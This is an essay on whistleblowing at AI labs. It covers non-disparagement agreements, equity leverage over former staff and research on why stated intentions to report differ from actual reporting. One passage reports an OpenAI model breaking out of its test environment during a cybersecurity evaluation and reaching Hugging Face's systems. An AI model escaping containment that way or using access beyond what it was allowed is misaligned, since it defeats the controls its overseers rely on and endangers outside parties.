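# Whistleblowing and non-disparagement agreements at AI labs: stated intentions, integrity tests and actual conduct

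## What whistleblowing, non-disparagement clauses and vested equity are

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a governance researcher in 2022 and, as TIME reports, resigned two years later. OpenAI asked him to promise never to criticise it, and he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned if he refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused and that the company backed down in response to press coverage.

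People in organisations commonly learn of something harmful and have to decide whether to tell anyone. Researchers have studied that decision for decades, more often by asking people what they would do than by finding out what they did. At AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, exit contracts and company shares also affect the decision, and few employees anywhere have as much money at stake.

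### Whistleblowing and its stages

Most research on whistleblowing starts from a definition that Janet Near and Marcia Miceli published in 1985, which *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, by Bjørkelo and Bye, calls the common one. Whistleblowing happens when a current or former member of an organisation discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act on the disclosure. The practice need not be illegal. Complaining to a friend who can do nothing about it does not count as whistleblowing. The inclusion of former members matters a good deal for AI labs.

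Some researchers define whistleblowing more narrowly. One survey wording that Bjørkelo and Bye reproduce excludes anonymous reports, reports made for personal profit, and complaints about being bullied oneself. The number of whistleblowers a survey counts in a workplace therefore depends partly on how the question is worded. For AI labs, the broad definition is the useful one, and it has to cover danger as well as wrongdoing.

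Whistleblowing is the last step in a sequence. A person first sees something or obtains direct evidence of it, then judges it wrong and notices that nobody is correcting it. Before deciding to act, the person concludes that the responsibility is theirs and that reporting is a real option, and weighs the possible benefits against the risks. Last, the person picks a channel, which can be internal (a manager, a hotline or the board) or external (a regulator, a legislator, the press or the public). People often use both. In a 1984 study by Miceli and Near that Bjørkelo and Bye describe, most of the people classed as external whistleblowers had also reported internally.

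People can drop out at any of these points, so the reporting rate depends on whom researchers count. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, has run large surveys since the 1980s that set the pattern for this research. Respondents first say whether they personally observed any of 18 kinds of wrongdoing in the past 12 months, then pick the most serious case, then say whether they reported it. Those who saw wrongdoing are called observers, and observers who kept quiet are called silent observers. The reporting rate is the share of observers who reported. If 100 people in a workforce of 1,000 saw wrongdoing and 30 of them reported it, the rate is 30%, not 3%. The other 900 are left out because they had nothing to report, so their silence doesn't show that they were afraid to.

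### Why AI labs are a hard case

The federal survey's list includes taking bribes and demanding sexual favours in return for a job, which a witness can quickly recognise as wrong. The harms that people at AI labs worry about are seldom as obvious.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose new model beats its competitors on many benchmarks. A routine internal safety test reveals that a user who gets round the model's restrictions can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks, which the testers expect would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get past, and it misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold think a resourceful prosecutor might be able to prove charges after a disaster, but they call the illegality of the company's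 conduct "highly uncertain". An employee who took the results to a government agency in confidence might have had no legal remedy if the company then fired her, because existing protection mostly covered reports of lawbreaking.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in an open letter in June 2024 that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Sayidali and colleagues describe a later incident that comes close to an example. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned a government body.

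The second difficulty is that outsiders cannot see most of this. Bullock and Arnold write that the people able to identify a model's risks will often be the ones who built it. Unlike a chemical leak, which a neighbour can smell, an internal test result is visible only inside the company. Only one team may be in a position to notice a problem, and if that team is small, an anonymous report is easy to trace.

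Companies, however, have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad right to disclose would let a disgruntled employee take them to a competitor. An employee can also be mistaken. Judging that a model is dangerous means making a forecast, and competent colleagues looking at the same test may disagree in good faith. That makes the second stage, judging that something is wrong, much harder than it is with a bribe, so reporting rates from studies of theft or fraud may not apply to AI labs.

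### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and the general release

If the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case left the company, three kinds of contract terms might limit what she said next. News reports often call all three "NDAs".

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose non-public information, whether or not it is critical of the company. She could not reveal that the model had planned an attack in internal tests that would have shut down a power grid, or that it had passed its tests. Staff commonly sign such an agreement when they join. Kokotajlo had signed one, and it still bound him after he left. He turned down a further promise not to disparage the company.

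A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Saying "Anyone who reads the company's published safety policy can see that it is too weak" would breach the clause, although it reveals no secret. According to Bullock and Arnold, OpenAI's terms covered such criticism and applied indefinitely. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that a former employee broke the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was content with the company or bound by the agreement.

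A general release is a document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. An employee who was dismissed for reporting test results, for example, would give up the right to sue over the dismissal, though she might still be able to talk about it. Employers often add other promises to the release. OpenAI put its non-disparagement provision in one, so even employees with no plans to sue had good reason to read it closely.

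Bullock and Arnold see some chance that a court would not enforce such terms against a real whistleblower. But they point out that the prospect of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the company would lose.

### Vested equity and the hold it gives

Technology companies, and start-ups especially, often pay staff partly in equity and restrict when they may sell it, as Business Insider explains. The equity vests, which means that the employee comes to own it in instalments by staying. Take someone who receives 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years and who leaves after two. She keeps 2,000 and loses the rest. The 2,000 are vested equity: pay for work she has already done. (OpenAI's staff held "units" in 2024, a claim on profits, but the principle is the same.)

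Shares in a private company are hard to sell because no stock exchange lists them. The holder usually has to wait for a tender offer, an organised occasion on which staff may sell. Sharecast News (2025) reported that current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion. The Chinese technology outlet 36氪, in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), puts the number of sellers at about 600. By its account, OpenAI let people sell only shares they had held for two years and capped each seller at $30 million; about 75 people hit the cap, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Those details rest on unnamed market sources. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* describes a further sale of about $7 billion in 2026, in which OpenAI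 bought the shares itself.

An employer's leverage usually fades once someone leaves, but a company that controls who may sell its shares, and when, can keep it in two ways. It can threaten to cancel a former employee's vested equity, or it can let her keep every share but exclude her from the sales. OpenAI's paperwork contained both threats. After one departing employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company stopped mentioning cancellation and wrote, in documents that Vox reviewed, that without a signed general release "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

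Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then stated that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign; Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his words. Taken alone, that statement rules out cancelling equity but not blocking its sale. Owners can't raise money from shares they can't sell, and a former employee can face the threat of exclusion at every tender offer for as long as the company stays private.

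Even without any threat from the employer, a former employee with unsold shares loses money if the company's reputation suffers. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company went public and a further waiting period passed. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*. He was giving the interview because he had just told a large online audience that the leading labs were overvalued. The financial interest encourages silence but does not guarantee it, though Ho was talking about share prices, which is very different from exposing a danger.

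A stock market listing gives an employer less control over when staff can sell their shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had no public market for its ordinary stock before its offering, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Until then, staff relied on arrangements such as the tender offer described in February in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November, so former employees now wait for dates set in a prospectus rather than for an invitation to sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that current and former employees, directors, officers and consultants, excluding the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and that the remaining locked-up shares become available for sale in stages over about a year.

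Employees still have a large financial interest in their company after it lists. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion in total (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of nearly $44 million each, though the shares are unevenly distributed. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), so its staff still depend on tender offers to sell their shares.

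### Two meanings of "predict"

Predictions of whistleblowing can be judged on level, meaning how many observers will report, and on ranking, meaning which observers are more likely to report. A method can do well on one and fail completely on the other.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 observers are asked in advance whether they would report wrongdoing, and all of them answer. They all then witness real wrongdoing, and 20 people in each group report it.

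| | Said yes, reported | Said yes, stayed silent | Said no, reported | Said no, stayed silent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Group B | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0 |

In group A, 80 people said yes and 20 reported, so stated intentions overestimated the number of reporters by a factor of four. They still helped identify who was more likely to report, since a quarter of those who said yes did so and none of those who said no did. In group B, 20 people said yes and 20 reported, so stated intentions matched the total exactly. But they didn't help identify who was more likely to report, because people who said no reported just as often (16 of 80) as people who said yes (4 of 20).

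The correlation in the last column measures ranking only. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, answers and conduct match perfectly, at 0 they are unrelated, and below 0 the people who said yes are less likely to report than those who said no. Group A reaches just 0.25 even though everyone who reported had said yes, because that is the highest correlation possible when 80 people say yes and 20 report. A large gap between the number who say yes and the number who report can therefore lower the correlation too, so a low correlation does not by itself prove that people's answers were meaningless.

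There is little data on whether people who say they would blow the whistle actually do. A 2005 review by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled the research on whistleblowing and found only two studies that had measured both intention and action. The average correlation between them was 0.05, close to zero. Bjørkelo and Bye checked 40 later publications that cited the review and found none that linked intention to action.

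Bjørkelo and Bye also doubt, with good reason, that 0.05 is the true figure. In one of the two studies, researchers asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who took or gave away French fries, and whether they had reported any such theft in the past year. The correlation was 0.18, but it compares present intentions with past conduct. A worker who had reported a colleague and suffered for it might well have resolved never to do so again, which would lower the correlation. Bjørkelo and Bye found no study that had measured intentions first and reporting afterwards. The 0.05 is therefore weak evidence about ranking and no evidence about the level.

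Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A board choosing between two candidates to run a safety team wants a ranking, and so does an employer who gives applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to identify dishonest or unreliable staff. Someone who wants to know whether a dangerous test result will be reported outside the lab needs the level, the actual chance that each person will report it. If five people have seen the result and each has an 80% chance of reporting it, at least one almost certainly will. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This assumes that the five decide independently. Colleagues who have signed the same contract, hold shares in the same company and watch one another for cues probably don't, and if they tend to stay silent together, the chance is lower.

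## Why a person's stated intention and later conduct can differ

An employee who promises to report a danger and later keeps quiet may have been lying. Psychologists and economists have several other explanations, most of which apply especially strongly to employees of AI labs.

### From intention to action

The psychologist Icek Ajzen, in *Theory of planned behavior* (1991), traces an intention to three things: the person's own view of the act (attitude), the pressure she feels from others to do it or not (subjective norm), and how easy she expects it to be (perceived behavioural control). Even a strong intention leads to action only if she has the opportunity, resources and cooperation she needs. An engineer at a lab might think reporting is right, expect her friends to approve and feel sure she could do it, then find that she no longer has access to the test results or that nobody at the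 regulator can interpret them.

Ajzen also says that a question about intention must match the act it is meant to predict. To predict whether people will donate money to the Red Cross, a researcher has to ask about exactly that, because people may answer differently about giving money in general. By that standard, "Would you report serious wrongdoing?" is a poor way to find out whether someone will send a particular test result to a government agency against her manager's wishes.

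Intentions generally predict behaviour fairly well. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled ten earlier meta-analyses, which covered 422 studies and, according to Prestwich and colleagues (2015), 82,107 people. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives the average correlation as 0.53, compared with the doubtful 0.05 for whistleblowing. At 0.53, intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. But much of this research concerns behaviour like exercise, which people can repeat every week and which no employer punishes. Relying on self-reports also makes the link look stronger. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) cites a review in which intention and perceived control explained 31% of the variation in behaviour that people reported themselves, but only 20% when researchers measured it objectively.

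*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments to test whether strengthening people's intentions changes what they do, which a correlation can't show. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the same ratio held at a lab, a training course that strengthened staff's intention to report would change their conduct about half as much as their intentions.

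Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did, and found that "inclined abstainers", who intended to act but didn't, accounted for most of the gap between intention and conduct. The National Cancer Institute, a US research agency, notes that this is especially likely when people strongly approve of the behaviour. For example, many people who say they will go for cancer screening don't, while few who say they won't go end up going. People also approve of reporting dangers, so a lab employee who says she wouldn't report one is probably more reliable than one who says she would.

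### Answers that cost nothing

A respondent may say yes because she wants to look good. An anonymous survey can reduce that problem, but it can't help if she believes her answer and is wrong about herself.

People tend to overstate what they would pay or do when nothing is at stake, which economists call hypothetical bias. Kanya and colleagues (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons and found that people said they would pay, on average, 3.2 times what they actually paid, with individual ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. A few extreme results can inflate such an average, and a median can be as low as 1.35, so there is no fixed ratio for discounting a promise.

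Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004), in *Explaining the discrepancy between intentions and actions*, asked 160 college students to vote on contributing $8 to a scholarship fund, some for real and some hypothetically. Support was higher in the hypothetical vote because students thought of more favourable beliefs about the contribution in that setting. An appeal designed to correct this bias eliminated it. The students' character therefore did not fix their answers, and changing how the question was presented made the hypothetical vote a better forecast of the real one.

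*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared what people said they would do in a moral choice with what others did when they faced it. Those who faced the choice each received £20 and had 20 chances to spend up to £1 of it on reducing painful electric shocks to a stranger. They knew that a random multiplier could turn what they kept into as much as £200. (The stranger was an accomplice, and the video of the shocks was a recording.) People who only read a short description of the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep anything. Those who faced it kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something.

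The researchers then added detail to the imaginary version in steps. In the most detailed version, participants met the stranger, felt a sample shock and made all 20 decisions. The money was still imaginary, but they kept about as much of it as participants with real money did. The groups were small (15 people in this version, 20 with real money), and the short version had one question instead of 20 decisions. Still, the result suggests that people mispredict partly because a short description leaves so much out. A survey for lab staff would probably get more accurate answers if it described the meeting with the company's lawyer and the balance of the share account.

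The difference between stated intention and later conduct matters for whistleblowing research because much of it relies on short descriptions of hypothetical situations. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the intention to report. In 117 of them, participants responded to a hypothetical scenario, and only 30 looked at past events.

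People also usually predict others' behavior more accurately than their own. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked people to forecast their own generosity and that of their peers, and found that they overrated themselves more. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers then put a comparable group in the real situation, for example by asking them to donate to charity, and the forecasts about peers were usually closer. An employee who wants to know whether she would report might do better to ask what a typical colleague would do. But predictions about others can also be badly wrong, as they were for the 74% of people FeldmanHall and colleagues surveyed who expected others to be kinder when the shocks were real.

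### Calm predictions of frightening moments

The economist George Loewenstein's hot-cold empathy gap is a more specific explanation. Calm people underestimate how much fear, pain or embarrassment will change what they want. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) asked 61 students whether they would tell a funny story to their class five days later for $2. In the group that answered in a neutral mood, 10 of 30 agreed. When the day came, only 4 were willing, and nobody who had declined changed their mind. A second group answered just after watching a frightening clip from *The Shining*, and only 2 of 31 agreed. The clip was unrelated to public speaking, but it apparently reminded them how anxiety feels.

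An employee filling in a survey is calm. She may expect to lose her job but not foresee how it feels to contradict a respected manager in front of the whole team. Van Boven and colleagues note that earlier researchers had cited embarrassment as one reason bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

People sometimes behave better than they predict, and strong feelings may be part of the reason. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) offered students $5 for getting at least ten of 15 tedious sums right, and told them that a software glitch would reveal any answer if they pressed the space bar. Students who imagined taking the test predicted that they would cheat on 4.82 sums on average, while those who took it cheated on 0.96. The test-takers also showed stronger bodily signs of emotion, which the researchers think helped keep them honest.

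The empathy gap implies that calm people will mispredict their own behavior, but not in which direction. Guilt or anger could push an employee to report something she had expected to ignore. I expect fear to outweigh those emotions more often in whistleblowing, because the students could do the right thing by sitting still, while a whistleblower has to act, usually against people she knows.

### Colleagues, loyalty and shared responsibility

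The more people who know about a danger, the easier it is for each of them to leave the reporting to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Nicholls and colleagues list the presence of bystanders among the factors researchers have linked to the intention to report.

Game theorists reach a similar result without assuming confusion or cowardice, in a model called the volunteer's dilemma. In this model one report is enough, and each colleague values a report by anyone at *v* but loses *c* by making it herself. She gets *v* − *c* if she reports, *v* if she stays silent and someone else reports, and nothing if nobody does. If each of *n* colleagues stays silent with the same probability *s*, reporting and silence are equally good when *s*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*v*. If *v* is twice *c*, someone who alone knows of the danger will report it. With two people who know, each reports half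 the time, and the chance of at least one report is 75%. With five, each reports 16% of the time and the chance falls to 58%. With twenty, it is 52%. Real colleagues can talk to each other, which may help, but they can also take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Loyalty can also make a person's conduct differ from their stated intention. In 2013 the psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young described whistleblowing as a conflict between fairness, which favours treating everyone by the same rules, and loyalty, which favours one's own group. They found that people who put fairness first were more willing to report. They measured only willingness, so the finding is open to the same doubts as other answers that people risk nothing by giving. Still, it suggests why the same employee might answer differently in a survey about ethics and at a team dinner.

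Anvari (2018), in *An Integrated and Empirically Tested Social Psychological Model of Whistleblowing*, adds that people belong to several groups at once. People who identify strongly with a larger group, such as a profession, feel more responsible for acting when a smaller group inside it violates the larger group's values. An AI researcher who thinks of herself mainly as a member of the scientific community should therefore be more willing to report her lab than one who thinks of herself mainly as an employee. The effect may weaken where staff believe their lab's success is the best protection for humanity, because reporting the lab then feels like betraying both the lab and humanity.

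### Slower pressures and the case for staying

An intention can also weaken before anyone tests it. Conner and Norman cite research on exercise in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when they stayed stable and at only 0.27 when they didn't. An employee may work at a lab for years before she sees something alarming, and by then her closest friends may work there too, which could make her less willing to report it.

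An employee's standards can also shift gradually. A lab might cut the time safety testers get before each release from eight weeks to seven, then six, and eventually two. An employee who would have protested a single cut from eight weeks to two may accept each smaller one, because she compares each schedule with the last and nothing terrible has happened so far. She may then break her promise to speak up without ever deciding to, because no single cut seems serious enough to protest.

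Many people who have doubts about their employer tell themselves that they can do more good by staying, and they can be right. Suppose disclosing a danger has a 40% chance of getting it fixed but ends the employee's influence at the lab. If she stays and argues internally, she has a 20% chance of getting it fixed, and the same chance with each of four later dangers. Staying then fixes one danger on average (5 × 0.2), while disclosure fixes 0.4. Her replacement might also be less careful.

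The conclusion reverses if her real chance of winning an internal argument is 5%, since staying then fixes only 0.25 dangers on average. It also fails if the first danger is so serious that there may be no later ones to work on. She has to estimate her own influence while her salary, shares and friendships all give her reasons to estimate high. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which people talked themselves out of their intentions with convenient justifications. She can guard against this by counting how many of her last ten objections changed a decision, and by writing down in advance what would make her take a concern outside the lab. Staying also doesn't oblige her to keep quiet if she can report to the board or confidentially to a regulator.

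### An engineer's decision in numbers

A simple expected-value model shows how a sincere "yes" can become a "no" without the person's values changing. All numbers are illustrative.

An engineer would give up $3 million of her own money to be certain that her company fixed a dangerous model. She thinks disclosure has a 40% chance of working, so its expected value to her is $1.2 million. She weighs this against the chance of losing her equity, her career in the industry and her friends at work. When she answers a survey, she estimates the chances correctly but imagines each loss as a tenth of its real size.

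| Possible loss | Chance | Size imagined | Expected loss imagined | Real size | Real expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Career | 30% | $100,000 | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Friends | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $140,000 | | $1,400,000 |

In the survey, she says she would disclose because she values disclosure at $1.06 million more than the loss she imagines. When she has to decide, the real loss is $200,000 more than disclosure is worth to her, so she stays silent. To predict this, she would have had to imagine at least 86% of the real loss ($1.2 million of $1.4 million).

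She could also have judged everything accurately and still changed her answer. If her equity was worth $200,000 when she joined, her expected loss then was $500,000 and "yes" was correct. The company's success later multiplied the value of her shares by ten, which increased the amount she would lose by keeping her word.

Her final decision not to disclose is a close one. If she had put the chance of success at 50%, disclosure would have been worth $1.5 million and she would have gone ahead. Silence is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't care, and a modest change in protection or in the chance of being heard could alter the outcome.

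The model leaves out the fear of large losses, since it treats a 50% chance of losing $2 million as no worse than losing $1 million for certain. Many people would find the gamble worse. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury compared how people choose between gambles when the payoffs are real and when they are imaginary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes their conclusion that people facing hypothetical choices "cannot imagine how they would actually behave under high-incentive conditions". The model also doesn't describe the people who regard reporting as a duty and don't put a price on it. Sheeran and Webb report that a sense of moral obligation makes people more likely to act on their intentions.

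### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can enforce it. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 employees would report a serious danger. Management asks everyone to promise to report one, and 28 of those 30 promise, along with 63 of the other 70. Of the 91 people who promised, 31% would report, compared with 30% of all staff. Management has learned almost nothing from the promises, because nearly everyone had a reason to make one.

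Announcing an intention may even make a person less likely to act on it. Sheeran and Webb describe research on intentions that express who someone wants to be. People were less likely to carry out these intentions when others had taken notice of them, apparently because they already felt like the kind of person they wanted to be.

A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would not make the sacrifice it requires. Suppose 30 of 100 employees would report wrongdoing, and all 100 can keep their freedom to criticise the company only by giving up some of their shares. If 15 of the 30 do so, but only 3 of the other 70, then 83% of those who give up shares would report. But the other 15 who would report keep all their shares, so it would be unfair to conclude that everyone who does so would stay silent.

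Giving up money to stay free to speak is evidence of commitment only if the sum is in the right range. If a reputation for integrity is worth $50,000 to anyone's career, an uncommitted person will give up as much as $50,000 for it. Someone who also values her freedom to speak at $300,000 will give up as much as $350,000, so only a sum between $50,000 and $350,000 distinguishes her from the uncommitted person. The same sum is also a much weaker signal from a person with $50 million than from one whose shares are her only savings.

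The loss a person expects when she decides matters even if she never suffers it. Kokotajlo stood to lose the money when he refused to sign, so his refusal was evidence of how much he valued being free to speak, even though OpenAI later backed down. It doesn't show whether his judgement about the risks was correct.

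## Surveys: people who say they would report and people who did

Most of what researchers know about whistleblowing comes from two kinds of survey. In one, they describe wrongdoing to people who may never have seen any and ask what they would do. In the other, they look for people who have seen wrongdoing and ask what they did.

In 2020 Gallup asked employees whether they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it in the future, and nine in ten said yes. Yet only 40% of employees who knew of unethical behaviour had reported it, according to Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*. The gap was widest among staff who manage nobody, but it also existed among executives. Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* gives similar figures, with more than 85% saying they would report and less than half having done so, but Ethisphere sells ethics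 services to companies and benefits if the gap looks large.

The 90% and 40% figures describe different groups of people, so the gap between them doesn't show that half of all employees break their word. Anyone can say whether they would report wrongdoing, but only people whose workplace has given them something to report can say whether they did, and those workplaces may also be worse places to report it.

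### What each design can measure

Bjørkelo and Bye describe several ways researchers have asked about intentions to report wrongdoing. Keenan listed ten kinds of wrongdoing, such as bribery and theft of funds, and asked managers whether they would feel personally obliged to report each one. Ellis and Arieli gave Israeli army officers a specific case in which a superior had falsified how long engines ran during drills. Liyanarachchi and Adler asked accountants how likely the person in a story was to report, which may work better because people tend to predict others' behavior more accurately than their own. Researchers treat all of these answers as measures of intention, although feeling a duty to report, planning to report and guessing what someone else would do are different things.

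Scenarios let researchers control details that they cannot control in real cases of wrongdoing. For example, they can randomly assign half the respondents to read that the wrongdoer is a friend and the other half that he is a stranger. A large difference between the two groups' answers then probably comes from the friendship.

Surveys of observers cover real conduct but rely on people's own accounts of it. Suppose 100 people saw wrongdoing and 40 reported it. By the time of the survey, 20 of the other 60 have decided that it was nothing serious, so they answer that they saw no wrongdoing. The measured reporting rate is then 40 out of 80, or 50%, instead of 40%. If ten of the remaining 40 non-reporters remember grumbling to a colleague as making a report, the measured rate rises to 63%.

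A survey of current employees can also understate the rate, because it misses reporters whom the company dismissed or who left in disgust. If half of the 40 reporters have gone and everyone else answers honestly, the measured rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. A true rate of 40% could therefore appear as anything from 25% to 63%.

### How often observers report, and what happens to them

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation, has surveyed employees since 1994. Its latest US survey covers 2023 and had more than 2,800 respondents. ECI (2025) found that 46% of employees had observed misconduct. Of those, 64% had reported it, down from 71% in 2020 and 75% in 2017. ECI put perceived retaliation at 49%. If that is a share of the people who reported, then out of every 100 employees, 46 saw misconduct, 29 reported it and 14 perceived retaliation. According to Jaeger, 46% of reporters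 in ECI's global survey perceived retaliation in both 2020 and 2023.

Ethisphere's newer figure is lower. In its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million responses from 98 companies in 58 countries, half of the employees who witnessed misconduct had not reported it. A sample that large removes most random error but none of the errors of memory and departure described above. Wording probably explains part of the spread between 40% and 64% as well. Gallup asked about "unethical behavior" and ECI about "misconduct", and reporting rates will be higher in surveys that count telling one's own manager as a report.

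Retaliation rates are hard to interpret. In ECI's US survey, retaliation and reporting both fell between 2020 and 2023, though one would expect reporting to rise if less punishment encouraged people to speak. In an earlier set of ECI results, in PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*, the two rates were also high together in India, which had the most reporting (82%) and the most retaliation (74%). Russia had the lowest reporting rate (37%).

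One possible reason is that only people who report can suffer retaliation for it. Suppose 50 of 100 observers have managers who would retaliate. If all 100 report, half of them suffer retaliation. If 40 of those 50 see the danger and keep quiet, only 10 of the 60 who report suffer retaliation, and the rate drops to 17% even though the managers are the same. A low retaliation rate at an AI lab would therefore be reassuring only if most staff with concerns were raising them.

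In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members and 19% of employees said they'd had concerns about misconduct in the past two years that they chose not to report. These are shares of everyone asked, not only of those who saw misconduct, so the figure for board members may be higher because they see more of it. In ECI's US data, 46% of employees saw misconduct and 36% of those didn't report it. That is about 17% of all employees, close to EY's 19%.

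### Do the same things go with intention and with action?

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. It found only two studies linking intention to action, so its main comparison was indirect. It compared the factors associated with intention in some studies with those associated with actual reporting in others. Overall, characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing had stronger links with intention than with actual reporting.

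| Factor | Intention to report | Actual reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Greater threat of retaliation | Lower | No relation |
| Higher job satisfaction | No relation (−0.01) | Higher (0.19) |
| Workplace climate that favours reporting | Higher | Higher |
| More senior job | Higher | Higher |
| Greater age | Higher | Too few studies |

The results for gender and length of service also differed between the two kinds of study. Women and longer-serving staff were more likely to have actually reported.

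Studies of actual reporting usually measure the supposed causes of reporting after it has happened, as Bjørkelo and Bye point out. This is a good reason to doubt what the first row suggests at face value, that the threat of punishment deters people only when they imagine reporting. In 1984 Miceli and Near asked US federal employees how confident they were that nobody would punish them for reporting, and whether they had seen and reported wrongdoing in the past year. Those who had reported externally expected the most retaliation, followed by silent observers, people who had reported only internally, and those who had seen nothing. But some of the external reporters may have expected retaliation only after they reported and experienced it, so their answers don't show how much they feared it when they decided to report.

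Job satisfaction may also be a result of reporting, since an employee who reported something, saw it fixed and kept her job has good reason to be happier at work. Gallup's finding on trust, which Wetherell and Pendell emphasise, has the same problem. Reporting is 24 percentage points higher among employees who strongly agree that their employer would do what is right about an ethical concern. That trust may lead people to report, but it may also come from having made a report that the employer handled well.

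Bjørkelo and Bye have more confidence in findings about stable traits, because reporting is unlikely to change those traits. For example, whistleblowers tend to be more extroverted and domineering than silent observers.

Scenario experiments avoid the timing problem, and 22 of them together explain a surprising finding in the 2005 review by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, that people were more willing to report someone they were close to. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) pooled these experiments and separated personal closeness from closeness in rank. Willingness to report fell by 0.46 standard deviations when the wrongdoer was a friend or a member of the same group. It rose by 0.34 when the wrongdoer was near the respondent in rank rather than far above. Combining all the experiments hid both effects. At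 an AI lab, the person who skipped a safety test may be both a peer and a friend, so the two effects would work in opposite directions.

These experiments measured only intentions, and few researchers have studied both intentions and actual reporting. Of the 40 later publications that Bjørkelo and Bye checked, 15 examined intended reporting and 8 examined actual reporting. One, Rothwell and Baldwin's study of police agencies in Georgia, examined both but did not link them. In that study, supervisors were more willing to report and had reported more often, while a climate of friendship within the team generally explained only willingness.

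### One questionnaire for both groups

Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, compared the two groups more fairly by asking them closely matched questions in a single survey. In 2017 he surveyed 1,416 employees of companies with at least 100 staff, split about evenly between China, Germany and Russia. He first asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Almost one in five had, and they said whether they had reported it. The others imagined discovering such a crime and rated how likely they were to report it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Some people skipped questions, which left 233 with a real case and 935 with an imagined one.

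Oelrich scored people with a real case as 5 if they had reported it and 1 if they had stayed silent. Their average was 2.70, which means that about 42% had reported, close to Gallup's 40%. The average in the group with imagined cases was 3.35.

The score of 3.35 can't be converted into a percentage. It lies between "undecided" and "rather likely", and about a third of the people with an imagined case chose "undecided". In practice, an employee who never decides stays silent. Some of the gap between stated intentions and conduct may therefore come from indecision rather than from people failing to do what they said they would, a difference that is lost in a poll that accepts only yes or no.

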